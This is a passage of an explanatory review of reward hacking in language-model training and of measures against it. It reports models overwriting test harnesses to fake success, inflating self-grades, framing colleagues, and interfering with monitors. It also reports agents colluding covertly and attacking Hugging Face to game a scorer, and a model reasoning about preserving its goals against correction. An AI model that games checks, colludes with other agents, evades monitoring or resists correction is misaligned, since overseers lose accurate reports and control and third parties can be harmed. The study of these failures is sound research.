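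Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from its choices. The researchers trained a language model to please one of the smaller models and tracked how the large one scored the results. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted this formula:

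true score = *d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The table uses invented values, with α equal to 1.

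| Distance *d* | True score if β = 0.4 | True score if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 3.05 |
| 16 | −1.74 | 2.69 |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher, but still declined afterward. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because training produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its examples, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

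One common precaution is a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. In this experiment, it worked like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not make the answers better at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and that the formula may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

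The rise and fall also appears in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula fits these methods well, but a simple quadratic curve in *d* fits about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit rule for how that amount changes the curve. The general shape is therefore better established than the formula.

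### AI judges with checklists

For questions with no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, developers can use another language model as the judge. The judge receives a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and checks whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used each of two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, to train a seven-billion-weight model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. A panel of three more advanced models from different companies also marked the answers, but its marks never affected training. On the model's answers from before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria. The weak judge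 agreed on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria.

The weak judge's score rose sharply in training, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
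|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

This share could rise simply because the model had run out of real improvements to make, which would leave the judge's random mistakes as a larger part of the new credits. But with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same growth in false credits under the weak judge. Each set-up had only one training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

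The judges made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or were merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the model was producing more of the kinds of answers that already fooled the judge and wasn't finding new ways to fool it.

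Even an accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After a model trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's for 86 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

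About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something in an answer, and less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing this balance would prevent the decline, so their explanation rests on correlations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to test causes more directly, by planting known biases in the judge and seeing which hacks follow.

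### Shortcuts in text games

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games for testing AI agents, into text. In some of the games, the agent receives a flawed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the agent should never take a certain shortcut, but it loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present.

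Before training, small Qwen2.5 models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score. Training on the reward alone created a gap between the two scores.

| Game | Model size | Reward after training | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
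| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

The model was trained with GRPO. It made four attempts from the same starting point, and training reinforced those that did better than the group's average. Once all four attempts go back and forth over the same arrow, they earn about the same reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging the model to explore, letting it see more of its past moves and rewarding varied output, but none of these changes removed the hacks.

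Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models are competent enough to spot an easy source of reward at once, so they settle on it before they discover the intended behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small models would have gained little or nothing by trying the intended behaviour. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned a reward of about 24, barely more than the 22 that the small models got from their loop. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the intended behaviour when nobody is watching.

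Some of the failures may also have come from confusion, since the prompts never explained the goal. When the researchers told another large untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. That was still less than half of the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods ask a model to judge its own answers. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when those judgements become the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple sums, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one version, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a second, the models also graded themselves, but the grades had no effect on the reward. In the third, each model's grade was its reward.

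Theory predicts that the models in the last version will give themselves perfect grades. Suppose honest grading earns a reward of 0.2 per round and a perfect grade earns 1. An honest grade earns 0.8 less, and it can't lead to higher rewards later, because the model could already give itself a perfect grade in every later round. The argument holds as long as the model can influence the measurement, keeps that influence, and can't earn as much honestly.

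When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With a reward from outside the model, quality was about 0.20. Llama's grades no longer depended on how good the summaries were, so training did nothing to preserve their quality.

Self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not affect it. Part of this excess may come from the outside measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and gives even good summaries a low score. The film reviews allow a cleaner comparison because each has a clear right answer. The excess for reviews was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward, and close to zero or negative when they did not.

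A model that hacks its reward may still do the task. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right. The experimenters gave the models control of the reward, much as Olds gave his rats a pedal, so the study doesn't show whether a model would seek that control itself.

### Does hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also become less trustworthy in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible hacks through made-up documents or instructions, then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own products. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only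 Setting*, the models that learned to hack also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to accept their developers' aims. The effect was strong and appeared in all the evaluations.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced this result, using versions of the same six tests of misconduct. The table shows the models that learned to hack after reading documents that described the loopholes.

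| Model | Average misconduct in six tests | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from one test, which checked whether the model would frame a colleague. In the first run, this test accounts for 10.8 (65 ÷ 6) of the 12.8 points. Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than a copy trained the same way without the loopholes. The comparison was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its copy also became somewhat worse. In the version that combined the documents with a description in the instructions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but scored lower for misconduct.

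Yudelson and Ivanov found reward hacking with almost no wider misconduct. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests, and left the models to discover the hacks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game, though they often gave up after one attempt. They scored close to zero on the six tests of misconduct, except for one in which Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training.

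The results of a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, fall between these. The researchers trained a large model in 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It still behaved well when there was no clear grader. This is close to what Mallen and Shlegeris would expect of a model that aims for reward.

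### Why the results differ

Yudelson and Ivanov found that both Kimi and GPT-OSS become broadly misaligned when they learn by imitating bad examples, so the choice of model is probably not the main reason.

The made-up documents may matter more. They could teach a model that reward hacking is one trait of a malicious character, so that a model that learns to hack also takes on the character's other traits. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents increased misconduct in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. But the documents can't be the only cause, because one Olmo model that learned about the hacks only from its instructions framed a colleague in 27 per cent of tests.

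The variety of hacks might also make a difference. Golechha and colleagues used three that worked on every problem, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models needed many. If a model always uses the same trick, cheating may become part of its character, while a model that uses many may learn each as a technique for a certain kind of task. Yudelson and Ivanov say they thought of this explanation after seeing their results, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's. They also say that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned to produce a stronger effect.

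With a higher KL penalty during training, Olmo 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. Golechha and colleagues suspect this pattern reduces wider misconduct, because the model may be repeating a memorised trick without considering that it is cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov used no KL penalty, so it can't explain their result.

The results may depend heavily on whether a test makes the score obvious. Yudelson and Ivanov's models pursued reward most when they could easily see how to get it, and Anthropic's reward seeker misbehaved when there was a clear grader. The evidence that hacking spreads to other tasks with a visible score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes how a model behaves everywhere. This is only partly reassuring, because many of an agent's real tasks may contain something that looks like a score.

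### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation to influence a score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

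OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

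The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take that risk, so reward-seeking alone doesn't explain their behaviour.

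The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so it can't establish that training on flawed rewards taught the agents to act this way. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. In its assessment of separate incidents in which its own models broke into real systems, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

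## Which training pressures have reduced reward hacking?

In experiments on small language models, repairing each loophole soon after the model finds it has reduced reward hacking the most. Penalties can stop hacks almost as well, but they need a reliable detector and tend to punish some honest work too. Using more graders, or keeping the model close to its original behaviour, has given mixed results. Other methods are meant to prevent wider misconduct even if the model hacks, or to give the model its own reasons to refuse. Researchers have tested only a few of these methods on hacks that were absent from training.

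### Making honest work pay better

A penalty for hacking works somewhat like the nausea that nicotine causes, or the penalty for each press in Metoyer's grid world. How large it must be depends on how much the model could earn honestly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned 3 more, so a successful hack earned 3.5.

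Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of hacks, wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, and takes away 3 points each time. If the model can solve a share *p* of the problems, then

average reward for hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

average reward for honest work = 0.5 + 3*p* − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3*p*

When hacking became established in these experiments, the model was solving about 35 per cent of the problems. At that rate, honest attempts earn an average reward of 1.25, which is more than hacking earns after the penalty. If the model could solve only 10 per cent, honest attempts would average 0.5, and hacking would earn more reward despite the penalty. The two earn the same when the model solves 20 per cent.

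Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking even without a detector, and they did. Every unmonitored run learned to hack on problems that the untrained model solved 20 per cent of the time. Only 60 per cent of runs did so on an easier set, which the untrained model solved 49 per cent of the time, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Similarly, most rats chose sweetened water over cocaine when they could have either.

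Wong and colleagues then tried two other tasks, one where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis and one where it could do so by adding invented facts to a biography. Combining easier problems, a more sensitive detector and a stronger AI judge reduced the first hack by about 23 percentage points and the second by about 86. But they conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without losing some performance, and they did not test the trained models on new kinds of hack. Training against a detector can also favour hacks that the detector misses, as can choosing models by a safety test before release.

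### Hacking that returns

Reward hacking can return after falling early in training. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, a similar chance to rewrite the tests for programming problems. During roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote genuine tests that their own code failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with a line that printed a success message. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

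Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned them so little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. With easier problems, Phi never went back to hacking, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them, did. Similarly, many rats that had chosen social contact over a drug went back to the drug when researchers delayed the contact.

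Their remedy, called Advantage Modification, uses the model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether someone was taking a shortcut, such as closing a customer's complaint without fixing the problem. The average difference in the model's activity between the two sentences gave them a "shortcut direction". They then measured how far the model's activity pointed in this direction on each attempt, and called the result *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average for attempts at the same problem. In the more successful version, they multiplied the reward of every above-average attempt by

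1 − α × σ(*z*)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as *z* increases from zero. With α set to 2, an attempt one standard deviation above average has its reward multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.73 = −0.46, so a hack that would have earned 3.5 points receives −1.6 points instead.

| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with no intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
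| Hacking when the shortcut direction is blocked as the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Hacking with Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| Problems solved with no intervention | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved with Advantage Modification | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Problems solved after training without the loophole | 15.2% | 6.8% |

This penalty is harsh because σ(*z*) is more than 0.5 for any above-average attempt, so setting α to 2 wipes out or reverses the reward for every such attempt, including honest ones. With α at 1, Phi still hacked 84 per cent of the time. The sentences had nothing to do with programming, so the method might also work on other shortcuts, but Wu and Tang tested it only on the loophole used in training.

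### Repairing the loophole

Developers can also change the environment so that the hack stops working. Animals stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, which psychologists call extinction, and Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, describe their method in these terms. In Del Giudice's list of defences against parasites, it comes closest to restricting access. It works as follows:

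1. The model attempts a task and keeps whatever reward it earns, even if it hacked.
2. If running the code reveals something suspicious, such as an altered test file, a separate AI agent proposes a repair to the environment.
3. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task itself unchanged, makes the hack fail, and still lets known correct solutions pass.

Lu and colleagues compared this with other methods on 256 programming tasks with eight types of loophole. They used Qwen3-4B again, but first trained it on a mixture of honest and hacking examples. Afterwards they tested each model on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open.

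| Method | Attempts that hacked during training | Attempts that hacked on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from an AI judge that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on what happens when the code runs | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Dropping tasks with a suspicious attempt | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
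| Ignoring suspicious attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the environment | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Three methods almost eliminated hacking, and they differed mainly in how much the model learned. The penalty based on running the code was applied to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, often because a correct program was slow. Training compares attempts in groups, and ignoring suspicious attempts left nothing to learn from in 18 per cent of those groups. Dropping whole tasks failed badly because a single false alarm removed a task, and only five of the 256 tasks were left by step 55.

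Repair avoids most of the harm from false alarms. A repair must make the suspicious attempt fail while correct solutions still pass. If the attempt was in fact honest, no repair can do both, because the tests treat all correct solutions alike. In two of the runs, all 448 repairs triggered by false alarms failed this check.

Lu and colleagues also tested two types of loophole that were absent from training, both of which left answers where the model could find them. The model trained without any remedy hacked in 26 per cent of attempts. The model trained with repairs never hacked, and neither did the one trained with the code-running penalty or the one trained to ignore suspicious attempts. This suggests that stopping hacks early by any of these methods helps against similar new ones. The new loopholes weren't very different from the training ones, some of which also involved leaked answers.

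Repairing the environment worked much less well when Lu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to hack. The repairs cut its hacking on the training tasks from 88 per cent to zero within two steps, but it still hacked in 86 per cent of attempts on new tasks with open loopholes. Similarly, a rat that has stopped pressing a lever in one cage because the presses are no longer rewarded (extinction) will often start again in a different cage.

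Repairing tasks before training misses many hacks because the untrained model can't yet find them. An agent that repaired tasks one by one before training fixed only nine of the 256, and the model learned to hack as much as it did with no remedy. When the researchers copied early repairs to similar tasks, they secured 192 tasks and cut hacking during training to 0.05 per cent. That model solved somewhat fewer new tasks than the one trained with continuing repairs (41.7 per cent). Each method had only one training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

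Some loopholes exist because there are too few tests. One task asked for the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. The tests covered only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model learned to answer 1 every time, which is wrong for 15. Lu and colleagues had the repair agent write extra tests for 32 tasks like this, and hacking fell from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent. They also tried checking some attempts against a trusted hidden test. This took 12,160 checks and reduced hacking to 0.17 per cent, but a test that affects the reward is no longer held out.

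Developers of larger models repair their training environments too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a language model, describes an AI agent that searched the training environments for exploits. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it found no more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that in a hardened coding environment, attempts that tampered with tests or searched a project's history for the answer passed less often than the average attempt. Training would then tend to make these behaviours rarer, even without a penalty.

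### Adding more graders

When the reward comes from an AI judge, there may be no single loophole to fix. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Several graders might distinguish them, as a mouse's tongue and gut distinguish sugar from sucralose. But AI graders often learn from similar data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

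Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent graders a panel is really worth:

effective number = *J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1) × ρ)

*J* is the number of graders, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | 4 graders | 10 graders | 100 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
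| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 graders takes 25 times as much computing as a panel of four and is hardly better. Developers can't find the shared errors by looking for disagreement, since the graders agree when they are wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never reveal such an error, so developers need an outside measure of quality.

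*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that panels of reward models reduced hacking but did not prevent several hacks that exploited errors the models shared. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, rewarding it based on how confident a grader was that each answer was correct. Accuracy rose, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Some solutions had come to rely on empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

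Giving the grader the true answers to a few questions helped more than adding three graders. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader had true answers for 10 per cent of the questions, and fell only slightly when it had them for 1 per cent. The experiment didn't test whether the model would go on to try other hacks, and many tasks have no true answer to supply.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

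Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from a policy they already trust, such as its policy before reinforcement learning. Young children's dislike of unfamiliar food protects them from poisons in a similar way, though it also makes them refuse food that is good for them.

*Correlated Proxies* offers a theory of how to set such a limit. It subtracts a penalty from the proxy score:

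proxy score − λ × √χ²

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the trusted one behave by comparing how often each reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The weaker the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the trusted policy, the larger λ should be.

The usual KL penalty is much weaker than a χ² penalty on behaviour that the trusted policy almost never shows. Suppose a new policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 0.1 per cent. If the two are otherwise alike, χ² is 9.8 and the KL divergence is 0.37. If the trusted policy spends only 0.001 per cent of its time there, χ² rises to about 1,000 and the KL divergence only to 0.83. The difference matters because proxies often fail in unusual situations. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, self-driving cars learned to block the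 entry ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster.

The table shows the true reward in three of the simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and blood glucose figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy with no limit | Proxy with the best χ² limit | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
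| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |

In the first two simulations, the limited policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 16 per cent, so staying close to the trusted policy meant giving up most of the possible gain. These figures are for the strength of limit that did best on the true reward, which developers normally can't measure. The method also needs an extra neural network to estimate χ².

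A limit like this doesn't require anyone to know the hack in advance, but these experiments didn't test policies on hacks that were absent from training. Lu and colleagues tested a KL penalty on such hacks, and it failed. The model began hacking at step 83 instead of step 72, and it exploited the new types of loophole in 29 per cent of attempts, slightly more than the model trained without a remedy. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like stopping training early. Lu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a χ² limit made a model less accurate at programming.

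### Telling the model that it may hack

Inoculation prompting allows the hack during training. Developers add an instruction that presents the hack as acceptable, train the model with it, and then remove it. They hope the model will learn to hack only when someone invites it to, without becoming dishonest in other ways. Similarly, most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam were no longer addicted after they went home.

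*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this reduced wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the models still learned to hack. The training had not rewarded these kinds of misconduct, so the study tested new behaviour, but not new reward hacks.

It is less clear whether inoculation also stops the hack itself once the instruction is removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could alter the test file. They hacked in nearly every attempt with the instruction and hardly at all without it. Results with the test-overwriting loophole have varied more. Some models rarely hacked after training, while others kept hacking almost as often.

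Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculated models can misbehave when a prompt contains cues related to the training instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without an instruction, but gave harmful answers to unrelated questions under some harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never made this claim without an instruction, but they made it nearly every time under the training instruction, and often under an instruction that said the opposite.

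*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and found the same weakness. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports fewer such triggers when an adapter, a small set of added weights, replaces the written instruction.

The danger may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself. Under the original instruction, it gave harmful answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had learned from another model's answers. Instructions similar or opposite to it no longer triggered harmful answers. But learning from its own answers did not clearly help another model, Qwen3-32B.

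### Giving the model its own reasons to refuse

People can refuse heroin because they judge the idea of taking it by what they care about now. Everitt and colleagues describe artificial agents that judge changes to their reward function in the same way. A standard agent evaluates tampering by the reward it would receive afterward, whereas a "current-reward-function" agent evaluates the result using its present reward function. By that measure, the agent gains nothing from changing the function so that everything earns points.

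Such an agent may also keep a mistake in its reward function from being corrected. One version of Everitt and colleagues' diamond-collecting grid world contains two rocks and one diamond, and the reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can have this corrected by visiting the user.

One type of current-reward-function agent foresees that a correction would change what it does later. Under its current reward function, collecting both rocks is worth 2 and letting a corrected version of itself collect the diamond is worth −1, so it avoids the user and collects the rocks. Another type plans as though its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects the diamond, as the designers intended.

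Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets people change it. The theory covers any way of altering the reward function, including ones nobody has foreseen, as long as its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the reward function has no direct effect on the outside world. An agent that guards its reward function can still exploit flaws the function already has. The theory is also hard to apply to language models, which need not plan by consulting a reward function.

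Researchers have instead tried training language models on the reasons for good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct then fell to about zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is evidence that the effects of training on reasons can carry over to new situations, though it is not specifically evidence about new reward hacks.

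MiMo-V2.6's developers expanded its earlier training with examples in which the model makes a mistake in its reasoning and then openly corrects it. They combined these examples with repaired environments, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One example is Kutasov and colleagues' failure when they trained on cases like the test.

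If a model does acquire lasting reasons of its own, it may also try to protect them. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Such a model might refuse to hack so that training does not turn it into one that hacks. But Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, and the model would then resist correction, much as the rock-collecting agent avoids the user.
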